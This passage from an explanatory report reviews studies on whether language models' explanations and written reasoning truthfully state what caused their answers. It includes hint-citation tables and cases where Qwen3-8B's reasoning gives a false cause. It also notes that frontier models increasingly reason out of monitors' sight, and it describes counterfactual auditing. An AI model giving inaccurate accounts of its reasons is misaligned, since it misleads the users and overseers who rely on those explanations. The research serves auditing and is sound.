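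Karvonen and colleagues also trained the Qwen models on explanations from such investigations. They then tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checked whether the models' explanations cited the hint.

| Model | Cites the hint when it changed the answer | Cites the hint when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 9% | 1% |
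| Qwen3-8B, after training | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 70% | 29% |

Training made the smaller model more likely to mention hints, but no better at identifying which ones had affected its answers. An evaluation that counted only omitted hints would have recorded a large improvement.

The results probably differ from Mayne's because the tasks differed, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. Mayne's questions listed a limited number of features, so an explanation could help just by naming the important ones. Karvonen's prompts were often long, and the causes were hard to guess. A loan application with thirty fields is closer to Mayne's questions, so a model's stated reasons may be a useful guide to its ordinary decisions but not to its strange mistakes.

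The two studies also reached different results on whether a model has special access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data, and the two did equally well. Any advantage from self-knowledge therefore seems small, and may disappear when another model can learn from the same data.

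### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text carries information, though it may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they gave readers the written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users.

But the reasoning can give the wrong cause or leave it out. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when they moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times. In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as a peace-seeker in 29 of 30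 responses, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A factor's absence from the written reasoning is therefore increasingly weak evidence that it did not affect the answer.

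Anyone who can query the model can test a reason given in its explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose an edit that would change their answer, then tests whether it does. If the explanation given to Applicant Two is that savings would have secured the loan, an auditor can add savings to the letter and resubmit it to the lender's model. Thirty responses to each version of a 1,000-token letter would cost about 53 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. This test would expose a false reason, but to find an influence the explanation omits, the auditor would still have to change other parts of the letter.
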